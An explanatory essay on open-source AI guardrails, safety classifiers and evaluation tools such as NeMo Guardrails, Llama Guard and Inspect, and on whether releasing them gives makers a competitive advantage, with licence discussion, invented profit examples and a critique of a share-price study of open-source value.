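# Open-source AI safety and reliability tools: the case for and against release, and whether it brings competitive advantage

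## What the tools are and what it means to open them

Open-source AI safety and reliability tools are programs, trained models and sets of tests that their makers publish for anyone to use. They help people keep an AI system within chosen limits or find out how it behaves. Some block harmful requests to a chatbot, while others ask a model questions and score its answers. AI laboratories, a chip maker, the British government and several nonprofits have released such tools, some of which they first built for their own use. Whether release benefits the maker is a separate question from whether it gives the maker an advantage over rivals, who receive the same tool on the same day.

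### One request, step by step

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant on a large language model, the kind of AI model that writes text, and a customer asks about the overdraft fee. Before the message reaches the model, it passes through a guardrail, which is software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or changes those that break a rule. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a guardrail toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA that works as a proxy between the user and the model. An input check first looks for abuse, including "jailbreaks", messages that trick a model into ignoring its rules. If the message passes, the toolkit matches it to a conversation path that the bank's developers wrote in advance (a question about politics might lead to a polite refusal), and the model drafts a reply. An output check then screens the draft before the customer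 sees it.

Such checks miss some harmful requests and block some legitimate ones. When Rebedea and colleagues ran both checks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system blocked close to 99% of a sample of very harmful requests, compared with 93% without the checks, but it also turned away 2% of legitimate requests. The model's own training therefore accounted for most of the blocking. For a bank, turning away two honest customers in a hundred would be a real drawback, even if the checks blocked six percentage points more harmful requests.

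Many guardrails use a safety classifier, a model that labels content as allowed or not under a policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Meta made by training a small language model on 13,997 prompts and responses. Meta's in-house red team, staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, labelled these examples. The classifier receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category violated. It judges the user and the assistant separately. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo, which counts as criminal planning.

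Output validators catch answers that are harmless but wrong, or that the bank's other software cannot read. NeMo Guardrails includes one that checks facts by giving a model the passage on which the answer should be based, here the bank's list of fees, and asking it to reply yes or no to whether the passage supports the answer. Rebedea and colleagues measured about 80% accuracy on a test where half the answers were false ones that another model had written to look plausible. At that error rate, the check is more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for deciding which ones to let through.

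A tracing tool records each step so that someone can later find where an answer went wrong. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, point out that live filtering also produces evidence of how people use a system and get around its filters. Classifiers can also run on stored data, where speed matters less. A developer might run a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on live traffic and Google's 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on stored data.

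Some months later, the bank wants to move to a newer model and needs to know whether the assistant will get worse. It uses an evaluation framework, which runs tests on AI models, records what happens and scores it. The questions or tasks, with their answers or scoring rules, form a test set, and one framework can run any number of test sets. When OpenAI published its framework, Evals, it included an example test set of ten logic puzzles that its own GPT-4 got wrong. The payments company Stripe had used Evals to measure the accuracy of a documentation assistant. The bank may also want a red-teaming tool, which probes a system for weaknesses so that its owner can fix them. François and colleagues list one called the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, which acts as a hostile user and tries to trick the system in several ways using plain language.

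These categories overlap. For example, the industry consortium MLCommons based a trial safety benchmark on Llama Guard classifiers, using a tool for filtering live traffic to grade test responses.

### A short history

The best-known releases came within three years:

- **March 2023.** OpenAI released Evals together with GPT-4, as Fortune (2023) reported on 14 March.
- **2023.** NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, which Cohen, in *Right on Track*, presented as the product of several years' research.
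- **December 2023.** Meta released Llama Guard.
- **May 2024.** The UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, an evaluation framework. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) called it the first such platform from a state-backed body.
- **October 2025.** Anthropic released Petri, in which one AI model tests another and a third scores the transcript.
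- **October 2025.** OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that applies whatever written policy its user supplies.

Many more tools have appeared since then. On 20 November 2026, the Agent Security Index, a directory of products for securing AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions), listed 102 tools. Of these, 42 were open source, and 28 had been bought or belonged to a parent company.

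### The parts that a maker can open or keep

A release rarely covers everything. NeMo Guardrails and Inspect consist mostly of code, so anyone who has the code has nearly the whole tool. A classifier also has weights, the numbers set during training that determine its verdicts, and the labelled examples it learned from. An evaluation has test questions, which the maker may withhold so that nobody trains a model on them. The maker can also keep a hosted service, in which it runs the tool on its own machines for customers, and the right to decide which changes enter the official version.

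Inan and colleagues said they published the weights of Llama Guard because of shortcomings in the moderation services then available from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Those services ran only on the vendors' computers, each had a fixed policy, and customers could not retrain them. A bank with Llama Guard's weights can run the model on its own computers, add a category for unlicensed investment advice and train it further.

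Outsiders can discover a bias by testing a classifier, but they need its training data to establish where the bias came from. Early versions of Google's Perspective, a classifier for toxic comments, rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay". François and colleagues trace the fault to training data in which such words often appeared in abuse.

As of April 2025, classifier makers differed in how much of their tools they had released, as a selection from the survey by François and colleagues shows.

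| Classifier | What it checks | What its makers published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Harmful content | Weights | Llama licence |
| ShieldGemma | Harmful content | Weights | Gemma licence |
| Aegis (NVIDIA) | Harmful content | Weights, documentation | Llama licence |
| WildGuard | Harmful content | Weights, training data, documentation | Apache 2.0 |
| Lynx (Patronus) | Unsupported answers | Weights, documentation | CC BY-NC 4.0 |

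A company can also publish a tool related to the one it uses itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the released model as an open-weight version of an approach the company developed in-house in a tool named Safety Reasoner, which remains internal.

A developer can release a tool's code without giving up control over its development. Petri's code was open from October 2025, but Anthropic kept directing its development until it handed that job to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. Anthropic said it did this so that users would see the results as neutral. Anyone who dislikes a maintainer's decisions can start a fork, a copy of the code that is developed independently, but the fork begins without the original's staff or reputation.

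### Licences

Whether published code is open source depends on its licence. The usual standard is *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves licences. It sets ten conditions. Among other things, the licence must allow modified versions and let people sell the software or give it away without paying a royalty. The source code must be available in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it. The licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work. These bans on discrimination matter most for competition, because they rule out a licence that makes software free to everyone except the developer's competitors. The licence on Lynx in the table also fails the test, because it rules out commercial use.

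The main division among the licences that pass is between permissive and copyleft. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets others build closed products on the code. A copyleft licence, most often the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same rights. *What is copyleft?* describes permissive licences as giving freedom to the next developer and copyleft as giving it to everyone down to the end user. Riehle explains that the copyleft duty covers code derived from the original, not separate programs in the same collection, and applies only when the code goes to third parties. A company that alters a copyleft guardrail and runs it only on its own servers therefore usually doesn't have to share its improvements, although one variant, the Affero licence, closes that gap.

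NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI and gpt-oss-safeguard all use the Apache 2.0 license, so a rival can put any of them in a paid product without contributing anything back.

The older definition fits trained models badly, since nobody writes weights by hand. "Open weights" describes a model whose trained parameters can be downloaded, whether or not its data and training code are public. The Open Source Initiative treats this as a halfway stage because people can adapt such a model but cannot retrace how its makers produced it. For a system to count as open source, its *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the parameters, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, all the training data that the maker may legally share, and a detailed description of any data it may not.

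In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) objected angrily to that exception. He argued that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that tolerates secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative denies that training data is equivalent to source code. It argues that developers who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data, and that a rule requiring all the data would shut open source out of fields such as medicine.

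Schneier's objection has some force for safety classifiers. A written policy leaves borderline cases open, and in a traditional classifier the labelled examples settle them. But his standard would also exclude some of the tools people most need. A classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse learns from material that, as François and colleagues note, is illegal to possess or share in many countries.

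Everyday usage is looser than either position. OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard "open-weight", but in the same announcement the technology chief of ROOST, a nonprofit that helped test it, calls it open source. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* adds that an OpenAI usage policy applies alongside the Apache licence.

Open core is a business model, not a licence. TechTarget's *open core model (open core software)* defines it as offering a basic version of a product as free, open-source software and selling a version with proprietary additions. In a wider sense, the term also covers firms that charge for hosting or support. NVIDIA comes close to this wider sense with NeMo, the larger framework to which it added NeMo Guardrails. According to Cohen, NVIDIA offers NeMo as free code on GitHub, as a supported package for businesses and as a cloud service.

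### Public goods and competitive advantage

Software is non-rival, which means that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. If a thousand banks copy a guardrail, the next bank can still get the same one. A hosted service is rival because every message it checks takes up computing time. According to OpenAI, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of the total computing power for some recent launches. A classifier's weights are non-rival, but the machines that run it and the hours of the people who maintain it are not.

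Although code is non-rival, a company can still restrict its use by keeping it secret, charging for access, or using copyright to refuse permission to copy. Whoever releases code under an open-source licence gives up that control. They can no longer choose who uses the published version, and they cannot withdraw it by deleting their own copy, because others are allowed to pass copies on. Economists call something a public good when it is non-rival and nobody can keep others from using it. Openly licensed code comes very close to that, and it has the usual problem of free riding, which means using a shared good without helping to pay for it or maintain it.

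The maker of an open-source tool can still charge for hosting and support, withhold data, and reject other people's changes. The licence may also require modified versions to carry a different name, which the Open Source Initiative permits so that users know who is responsible for the software they run.

Competitive advantage is a gain in a company's position relative to its rivals. Profit is a different measure, which compares what a company earns after a release with what it would have earned without one. If a release changes the company's profit by *a* and a given rival's by *b*, it raises the company's profit when *a* is greater than zero. If we use profit as a rough but usable measure of position, the release gives the company an advantage over that rival when *a* is greater than *b*.

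Two invented cases show that whether a release benefits a company financially and whether it gives the company an advantage over rivals are separate tests. In the first, outside programmers fix faults in a published tool and save its maker $2 million, but a rival that adopts the tool saves $3 million because it no longer has to write its own. The maker benefits from the release, but its rival benefits more. In the second, a company spends $1 million on publishing a tool and earns nothing from it, while a rival that sells a similar product loses $4 million in sales. The company has lost money on the release but is in a stronger position against its rival.

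Whether release brings a competitive advantage also depends on the rival. An AI laboratory that publishes a free guardrail may take customers from a startup that sells guardrails, but it may also save a competing laboratory the expense of building its own.

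## How a company can gain or lose by giving a safety tool away

A company that publishes a safety tool can no longer charge much for the code, so any profit from the release has to come from elsewhere. The company may sell more of another product, see its tool become a standard, get useful work from outsiders, recruit better people or improve its reputation, but each of these gains depends on conditions that many makers of safety tools do not meet. The release also helps rivals, removes a selling point and brings in users who want help.

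### Selling more of another product

The best-known way to profit from giving a tool away is to sell a complement to it. Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other becomes cheaper or better, as with cars and petrol. The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky gave the classic statement of the argument in his essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002). He argued that most companies spending heavily on open-source software did so because it was good business. A company wants more demand for its product, and therefore wants the product's complements to sell at the commodity price, the low price that results when many sellers offer interchangeable goods. Supporting free software is one way to bring that about. IBM, for example, had a reason to fund free business software because it was becoming a consulting company, and companies that install such software often need consultants.

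The same reasoning applies to a guardrail. A bank might hold back a chat assistant because it fears what the assistant could tell customers. A free guardrail makes that fear less expensive to address, so the bank launches the assistant and then needs computing power, a model and technical support. The guardrail's maker profits if it sells any of these.

This works only if the bank was held back by the lack of a guardrail and then buys the complement from the guardrail's maker rather than a competitor. If the bank was waiting for its lawyers, giving the guardrail away won't help. A maker with a share *s* of the market for the complement can expect roughly *s* of each extra dollar that customers spend there, and its competitors get the rest. The maker would get about 80 cents with an 80% share and about 10 cents with a 10% share.

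The complement must also earn a decent margin. Spolsky's example is Sun Microsystems, which sold computers. Sun supported free software, which made sense for a hardware company. But it also promoted Java, which let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine and so made Sun's own computers easier to replace. Spolsky asked where Sun expected to make its money once both hardware and software were commodities.

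His account of the IBM PC bears more directly on competitive advantage. IBM documented how the parts of its PC fitted together so that other firms would make cheap add-in cards, and they did, which raised demand for PCs. Other manufacturers then used the same documentation to clone the PC legally. Microsoft had avoided giving IBM an exclusive licence to the operating system, so it could also sell it to the clone makers. IBM's openness enlarged the market, but competition drove down PC makers' margins while Microsoft prospered.

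Spolsky inferred these strategies mostly from what companies did, which makes it easy to find a complement after the fact. He acknowledged that when Netscape published the code of its web browser, its managers had probably just gone along with their programmers, whose plan happened to suit the business. The complement argument is therefore better for explaining how a release can benefit a company than for establishing why a particular company made one.

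### NVIDIA's free library and paid software

Among safety tools, NeMo Guardrails is the clearest example of giving a tool away to help sell a complementary product. NVIDIA gives the library away and sells GPUs, the chips on which most large AI models run, and a software package called NVIDIA AI Enterprise. Many guardrails are themselves AI models, so using them can increase demand for GPUs. NVIDIA advertises a benchmark in which up to five guardrails run in parallel on GPUs. According to NVIDIA, they make the system comply with policy about 1.4 to 1.5 times as well and add about half a second to each reply. A customer who copies this setup has to run up to five more checks on every exchange.

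The software package instead earns money from licences for production use. Developers can use the open library for anything, and they can download a packaged version, a "microservice" that runs as a separate program, free of charge for research, development and testing. To use AI Enterprise in production, they need a licence after a 90-day trial. According to NVIDIA's *Overview* of the package, paying customers get ready-made microservices for running models, long-lived versions that receive security fixes without changes to their interfaces, and support with agreed response times. A bank needs these services more than a student experimenting with the library does.

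NVIDIA's *Pricing* lists the subscription at $4,500 per GPU per year, or $1 per GPU-hour through a cloud provider, which comes to $8,760 for a GPU that runs all year. NVIDIA requires a licence for every GPU in any server that hosts the software. If a bank runs its guardrails on one GPU in an eight-GPU server, it pays for all eight, or $36,000 a year at list price.

NVIDIA meets the conditions for the complement route unusually well. Its library works with OpenAI's models and many others. This does little harm to a chip maker, whereas an AI laboratory that did the same would make its competitors' models more attractive. NVIDIA also has a large share of the market that benefits. *Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) describes NVIDIA's code as underlying nearly every AI workload.

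*Laws of Tech*, a later essay on Spolsky's idea, describes a more aggressive version, in which a company dominates one layer of a technology and encourages so much competition in the neighbouring layers that nobody can dominate them. NeMo Guardrails fits that description, whether or not NVIDIA intended it. NVIDIA presents the toolkit as a way to combine other makers' guardrails, and the toolkit has built-in connections to several commercial ones. If a bank can replace one vendor's filter with another's by editing a configuration file, it depends less on either vendor but still needs chips, which NVIDIA sells.

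This case is limited evidence. In the launch announcement, Cohen said NVIDIA's motive was to contribute to developers' work on AI safety. Some NVIDIA chips, including the H100 PCIe and the H200 NVL, come with five years of AI Enterprise, so for their buyers the software makes the chip more appealing but brings in no separate fee. Guardrails are also a small part of the AI Enterprise bundle. The price list shows the revenue from one more customer, but not how many customers came because of the free library.

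### Becoming the standard

A free tool can spread faster than a paid one, and wide use eventually becomes an asset. Customers write their rules in the tool's format, their staff learn it, and other vendors build products that plug into it. NeMo Guardrails, for example, has its own language, Colang, for describing how a conversation may go. A bank that had written two hundred conversation paths in Colang would have a reason to stay with tools that support the language. Even small differences can be enough to keep people from switching. Spolsky wrote that a free rival to his old browser had every feature he wanted, but he kept using the old one because he was used to one keyboard shortcut.

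However, the licence is permissive, so competitors can build Colang into their own products, and customers are then tied to the format rather than to NVIDIA. The maker of a standard benefits only if it sells something that the standard's users want and that competitors cannot supply equally well.

Two startups became popular but did not last long as independent sellers of guardrails. Oleksandr Yaremchuk, one of the creators of the toolkit LLM Guard, told the trade publication Help Net Security, in *LLM Guard*, that he wanted the toolkit to become the market's preferred open-source security toolkit, with a cloud version to follow. In January 2024 the security company Protect AI (2024) announced that it had bought the startup behind the tool, put downloads at more than 2.5 million a month, and promised a commercial version with extra features. Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company,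 later bought Protect AI. According to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, development then slowed, and the code became read-only on 9 July 2026, with no further fixes.

The other startup, Guardrails AI, offered a framework for checking and correcting the inputs and outputs of language models. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, bought the startup in September 2026 (Harvey, 2026). Harvey credited the framework with defining the concepts the industry now builds on and reported more than 250,000 downloads a month. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so neither startup's figure is a count of users. Popularity probably helped both startups find a buyer, but whether it made them much money is less clear, since Harvey did not disclose the terms.

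### Outside labour, hiring and reputation

Outsiders can improve a published tool at no charge. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, a copy of the release notes for NeMo Guardrails, credits five first-time contributors in the March 2026 version. Two of them updated the toolkit's connections to products from the security firms Trend Micro and Fiddler, and their account names suggest that they work for those firms. NVIDIA's own engineers did not have to write these updates, and the contributors presumably did the work so that their employers' products would work better with the toolkit.

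Outside contributions save a company work only if the ones it accepts are worth more than the staff time spent reviewing them. The saving is also hard to plan for, because open-source projects compete for the same limited pool of programmers. Spolsky thought that only the most exciting projects had more volunteers than they could use. Outsiders will readily write connectors to their own products, but they are less likely to volunteer for dull but necessary work on a tool's core.

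Users can also give the company information. Many customers had asked NVIDIA to make the toolkit less dependent on LangChain, a popular kit for building AI applications, and the May 2026 version made LangChain optional. It also introduced anonymous usage reports, which users can turn off. According to NVIDIA, the reports cover such things as which companies' models people connect and which safety features they switch on, but not prompts or replies. NVIDIA uses the totals to decide what its engineers should work on. A vendor with a closed tool would get such information only from its own customers.

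Publishing code can help with hiring because strangers can read a programmer's work before meeting them. The team seems to have been a large part of why Harvey bought Guardrails AI. The founders and staff joined Harvey's engineering organisation, and The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* reported that Harvey looks mainly for strong teams and treats its acquisitions as a form of hiring. For an ordinary employer, publication helps with hiring if it attracts people who would not have applied anyway, but competitors who want to recruit the code's authors can read it just as easily.

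A free tool helps a company's reputation only if potential customers notice it, can judge it and associate it with something the company sells. NVIDIA's experience is discouraging. In October 2026, more than three years after the release of its free library NeMo Guardrails, Kerravala wrote that "no one has considered Nvidia a security company", although it had offered security products for years. That is one analyst's impression, but an analyst who follows NVIDIA would probably have noticed if the library had given it a name for security. A flaw in a widely used tool can also damage a company's reputation. Kerravala cites a serious flaw in another NVIDIA program, the Container Toolkit. The flaw put much of the industry at risk because so many systems relied on the program.

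### What the company gives up

The most obvious drawback of giving a safety tool away is that rivals no longer have to build it, although NVIDIA probably loses little by this. Kerravala counts NeMo Guardrails among the NVIDIA products on which security companies such as Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Fortinet can run their own products. Check Point and Fortinet both sell guardrails, but for NVIDIA they are more like customers than rivals, since it promotes security products that include its safety components. A startup whose only product was a guardrail would be helping its direct competitors if it gave that product away.

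A rival that adopts the tool saves only part of the development cost, because it still has to adapt, test and update it. In Help Net Security's *OpenGuardrails*, Peter Albert, head of information security at the software company InfluxData, advises anyone adopting a free guardrail to validate it as rigorously as a commercial product and to commission an independent audit at least once a year.

Release also removes a selling point. If only one company's assistant has a reliable filter, some customers will choose it for that reason. How much the company loses by releasing the filter depends on how long competitors would have lacked one like it. Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails have been free since 2023, so a company now gains little advantage by keeping an ordinary content filter secret. It gains more by keeping secret a filter trained on one bank's own fraud records, because competitors cannot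 download anything similar.

A company that releases a tool also has to support it. Users report faults, ask questions and expect security fixes, and guardrails need more upkeep than most software because attackers keep changing their methods. Ben, who writes for Grepture, a company that sells a competing product, says that now LLM Guard's development has stopped, nobody will patch its code or retrain its detection models, and its scanner for leaked credentials will not recognise new formats that providers introduce. He has an interest in persuading LLM Guard's users to leave, but tools of this kind do become less effective without updates. A company can recover some of the cost by charging for support, as NVIDIA does. If it stops supporting the tool, people who relied on it may hesitate to adopt the company's next one.

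### A worked example

Suppose a company already has a guardrail for its own use and is deciding whether to publish it. The figures in this example are invented. They show the effect on the company's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, compared with keeping the tool closed.

| Effect of release | Ordinary guardrail | Guardrail that wins customers |
|---|---|---|
| Work saved by outside contributions | +0.4 | +0.4 |
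| Cost of supporting users | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Lost exclusivity | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Extra sales of a complement | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Net effect | **+0.8** | **−0.2** |

Releasing an ordinary guardrail gains the company $0.8 million a year. If the tool attracts enough customers to make exclusivity worth $1.5 million, release loses $0.2 million. Release breaks even when exclusivity is worth $1.3 million. Without the complement, releasing even the ordinary guardrail would lose $0.4 million a year, because outside contributions in this example exceed the cost of support by far too little to cover the lost exclusivity. To break even, a company with nothing else to sell would need far more outside help or a tool whose exclusivity was worth almost nothing.

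The complement figure is also the hardest to estimate. At NVIDIA's list price, $1.2 million in revenue, before costs, is a year's subscription for about 267 GPUs, or about 33 servers with eight GPUs each. That is a tiny amount for NVIDIA, but a small company might never sell that much, and it would have trouble proving that the free tool had brought in the sales.

The company can profit from the release and still lose ground to a rival. Suppose one rival adopts the ordinary guardrail and saves $1.0 million a year. In the earlier definition, the company's gain *a* is then 0.8 and the rival's gain *b* is 1.0, so the company ends up $0.2 million a year worse off relative to that rival. If adapting and testing the tool costs the rival $0.3 million, its gain falls to $0.7 million, which is $0.1 million less than the company's. If the rival also captures the $0.5 million in profit that the company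 lost by giving up exclusivity, its gain rises to $1.2 million, which is $0.4 million more than the company's.

### Open code with a private supply of attacks

A company can also publish its tool and keep the information that improves it. OpenGuardrails is an example. Thomas Wang of the company OpenGuardrails and Haowen Li of The Hong Kong Polytechnic University created and published both a safety model and the platform around it. The model covers 119 languages and dialects, and each organisation can define what counts as unsafe and adjust how cautious the system is. The company also runs the platform as a hosted service.

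Wang told Help Net Security that this service provides continuous information about new attacks on customers' systems. When somebody tries a new trick against one customer, the company can study it and improve the defence for every customer. A competitor who copies the published code gets the defences as they stood on the day of release, but no information about later attacks. Because guardrails go out of date quickly, this information could be worth more than the code.

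OpenGuardrails can run privately on an organisation's own computers, a selling point for banks and hospitals that do not want to send conversations elsewhere. But customers who choose that option presumably contribute few attacks to the common pool, and they may be the ones facing the most interesting attackers. The company also has to decide how soon to add what it learns to the free version. Doing so at once helps competitors too, but if it waits too long, the free version becomes outdated and attracts fewer users. Wang said that businesses had used the system for more than a year, but he gave no figures for revenue or for how much the live data improves detection. The approach is a plausible way to keep an advantage, but it is unclear whether it has worked.

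### Which tools companies choose to open

If complements and exclusivity matter as much as the argument implies, companies should open-source some kinds of tool more readily than others. The available counts suggest they do. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products on 20 November 2026, of which 5 (29%) were open source or had an open-source edition. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026*, from the same index, listed 16 products on 9 November, of which 10 (63%) were open source.

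Other records agree with the guardrail entries where they overlap. NVIDIA's project page confirms that NeMo Guardrails is open source, and Harvey's announcement confirms the sale of Guardrails AI. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* also lists LLM Guard as archived, with its last release in May 2025. Nobody has added code to Vigil, another entry, since January 2024. Of the five open guardrails, that leaves NVIDIA's toolkit, Meta's collection and Guardrails AI still active. By contrast, all ten open red-teaming tools had received changes within the previous twelve months.

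The gap could still be partly due to chance, because the samples are small. If guardrails and red-teaming tools were equally likely to be open, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The red-teaming list also includes two tools that are mainly for evaluation, the British government's Inspect and ETH Zurich's AgentDojo, both from public institutions. Without them, 8 of 14 red-teaming tools (57%) are open, and the probability rises to 16%. The guardrail list omits several open classifiers. Adding WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and OpenGuardrails would make 8 of 20 guardrails open, though a thorough search would no doubt find more closed products too.

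If the difference is real, makers may be keeping guardrails secret to avoid helping attackers. That alone doesn't explain the lists well, because companies freely publish red-teaming tools, which are ready-made collections of attacks.

The way customers use the two kinds of tool is a better explanation. A guardrail checks every message for as long as the assistant runs, so a vendor can host it and charge by volume or by subscription. A developer can run a red-teaming tool on an ordinary computer before launch and then stop using it. Microsoft sells its guardrail, Prompt Shields, as a cloud service and gives away its red-teaming tool, PyRIT, under the MIT licence. Several of the paid red-teaming platforms also include a product that runs continuously. Gray Swan and Adversa AI offer live protection, and Enkrypt AI includes guardrails in plans that start at $149 a month.

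The maker's other business also seems to matter. The three open guardrails that are still active now belong to a chip maker, a social media company and a seller of legal AI, none of which depends on guardrail sales. Most of the closed ones belong to cloud providers or to network and security companies such as Cloudflare, F5 and Fortinet, whose customers pay for guardrails as a feature. NVIDIA, which profits from computing whether the tools are open or closed, has opened both its guardrail toolkit and garak, a scanner that probes models for weaknesses. Promptfoo, the red-teaming tool on the list with the most GitHub stars, falls between the two approaches, with a free edition limited to 10,000 probes a month.

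## What studies of companies that publish software have found

The worked example above uses invented figures. Researchers have tried to measure real ones, though for open-source software in general rather than safety tools. Some have estimated what companies gain by publishing their own projects. Others have looked at companies that use a shared project or pay their staff to improve it.

### Reading a project's value from share prices

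Emery, Lim and Ye (2024), in *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation*, a draft from December 2024, studied American listed companies that publish projects on GitHub, the largest site for open-source development. If investors expect a project to raise a company's profits, its share price should rise when the project appears. Emery and colleagues therefore took each company's return over the release day and the two days after it, subtracted the return of the whole market, and estimated how much of the rest came from the project. Their formula, adapted from research on patents, is:

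value = *E* × *M* ÷ *N*

Here *M* is the company's market value on the day before the release, *N* is the number of projects it released that day, and *E* is the part of the return that the project accounts for:

*E* = δ*R* + √δ × σ × φ(*z*) ÷ Φ(*z*), where *z* = √δ × *R* ÷ σ

*R* is the three-day return relative to the market, and σ is the usual size of the stock's three-day ups and downs. φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. δ is the share of the variation in returns that reflects news about the project. Emery and colleagues estimated δ by comparing release periods with other three-day periods for the same company in the same year. Prices moved only slightly more around releases, so their estimate was 0.0353, which means they treat more than 96% of the variation as noise.

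The formula also assumes that every release is worth something to the company, because a company would not publish a project it expected to harm its profits. The method therefore cannot detect a release that was a mistake. This assumption also makes the estimate depend much less on the share price than one might expect. Suppose a company worth $1 billion, whose shares typically move by 3% over three days, releases one project.

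| Three-day return relative to the market | Value the formula gives the project |
|---|---|
| −10% | $3.4 million |
| −1% | $4.4 million |
| 0% | $4.5 million |
| +1% | $4.6 million |
| +10% | $6.0 million |

Even if the shares fall by 10%, the project's estimated value is $3.4 million. The estimate depends mostly on the company's size and the volatility of its shares. In the actual data, the logarithms of project value and company size have a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

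Emery and colleagues applied the formula to 29,543 projects released from 2015 to 2023 and found an average value of $842,849 and a total of nearly $25 billion, in 2023 dollars. Companies' shares beat the market by an average of 0.12% in the three days, but the average gain calculated with the formula was 0.27%, because of the assumption that no project has a negative value.

The dollar amounts are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Emery and colleagues attribute a median return of 0.14% to a release. For a company worth $1 trillion, as Amazon and Microsoft were for much of the later part of the period, that would be $1.4 billion for one day's releases. Yet they value Amazon's whole collection, released over nine years, at just under $8 billion. Misreading thousands of dollars as dollars in the calculation would explain a gap of this size. But correcting such an error would raise the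 average to about $843 million per project, which is not believable when half the projects had ten or fewer "stars", the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. Either way, the average of $842,849 is a poor guide to what a company would earn by publishing a guardrail. Percentage differences between projects are safer to use, because an error that multiplied every value by the same amount would not change them.

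Emery and colleagues tested whether the estimates were informative. Projects that later became more popular had received higher values at release. Among companies in the same industry and year, an increase of one standard deviation in popularity (a typical difference between projects) went with an 8.9% higher value. The researchers then recalculated the values 500 times, each time giving every project a random release date in the same year, and never found a link nearly as large as the real one.

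This placebo test is good evidence that something about the true dates matters, but that may not be investors' opinions. Because the formula divides by *N*, a project that shares its release day with one other gets half the value it would get alone, while the difference between a 1% fall and a 1% rise in the table changes the value by only about 6%. If companies release important projects singly and minor ones in batches, the important projects will get higher values even if investors never look at GitHub. Random dates could break up those batches and make the link disappear.

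### Licences and competition

Emery and colleagues found that projects under copyleft licences were worth about 10.5% more than projects under permissive ones, after allowing for popularity, company size and several other differences. They take this as a sign that being able to exclude others is valuable even in open source, since a rival may hesitate to build on code if it would have to publish its own additions.

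This is weak evidence for putting a guardrail under a copyleft licence. The correlations in the paper imply that only 1–2% of projects had such a licence, so the estimate depends on a few hundred projects at most. Companies may also choose copyleft for the projects they most want to protect, in which case the project's value would explain the licence rather than the reverse. Copyleft also does little about rivals that run a modified guardrail only on their own servers.

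The findings on competition are more relevant to makers of safety tools. Companies that could charge well above their costs, a sign of weak competition, tended to have more valuable projects, while companies in fast-changing markets tended to have less valuable ones. Emery and colleagues offer two explanations. A company with few rivals may keep more of the value its project creates, or it may be more willing to publish its best work because few rivals can exploit it.

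If the first explanation is right, a startup that sells guardrails in a crowded market would gain little by publishing even an excellent tool, because its rivals would take much of the benefit. If the second is right, companies in crowded markets publish their less valuable projects and hold back the rest, so the data are weak evidence of what the startup would gain from publishing a good tool.

Companies with more market power publish more on average, but a given company is most active on GitHub when its market power is below its usual level. It is also more active when its sales growth is weak. Emery and colleagues suggest that companies may use open source to defend their position, but say this needs more research. A company in difficulty might also publish code because it has given up on selling it.

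None of these results measures competitive advantage. In the earlier notation, Emery and colleagues estimate *a*, the company's own gain, but not *b*, the gain to a rival. If a project added $3 million to its maker's value and $5 million to a rival's, this method would record only the $3 million. Subtracting the market's return does not solve this, because the market consists mostly of companies that do not compete with the one releasing the project. Applying the same method to rivals' shares on the same days would estimate *b*, though just as noisily.

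### Whether the complement argument survives

Emery and colleagues found that projects supporting a company's commercial product were worth less than projects that stand alone. This contradicts the complement argument, which holds that companies that give software away to sell something else gain most from projects that support their products. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each project from 0, if it stands alone, to 1, if it exists only to support the company's commercial product. A project with a score of 1 was worth 17.5% less than one with a score of 0, even after they allowed for how novel each project was. Projects that scored at least 0.5 made up 54.1% of the sample, but in the average company they accounted for only 27.9% of the value of its projects. They concluded that supporting a commercial product is not a main driver of a project's value.

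However, their score measures how closely a project is tied to one product, which is narrower than the economic idea. A library from WhatsApp that stores translated text more compactly scores 0 because any Android app can use it. A kit for making WhatsApp stickers scores 0.8 because it is of little use elsewhere. But one product can raise demand for another without any technical tie. Free maps of hiking trails could increase sales of boots, for example, even if they worked equally well with every brand.

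NeMo Guardrails, for example, might get a low or middling score on this scale because it works with other companies' models and without NVIDIA's paid software. Yet that broad usefulness is part of what makes it a good complement to NVIDIA's chips.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Many closely tied projects are probably minor items such as sample code, which companies may publish in batches, and the formula gives projects in a batch lower values. Emery and colleagues do not list the number of projects released on the same day among the factors they controlled for. Investors may also have expected a large software company to publish supporting code for its products, in which case the share price would have reflected the benefit before the release.

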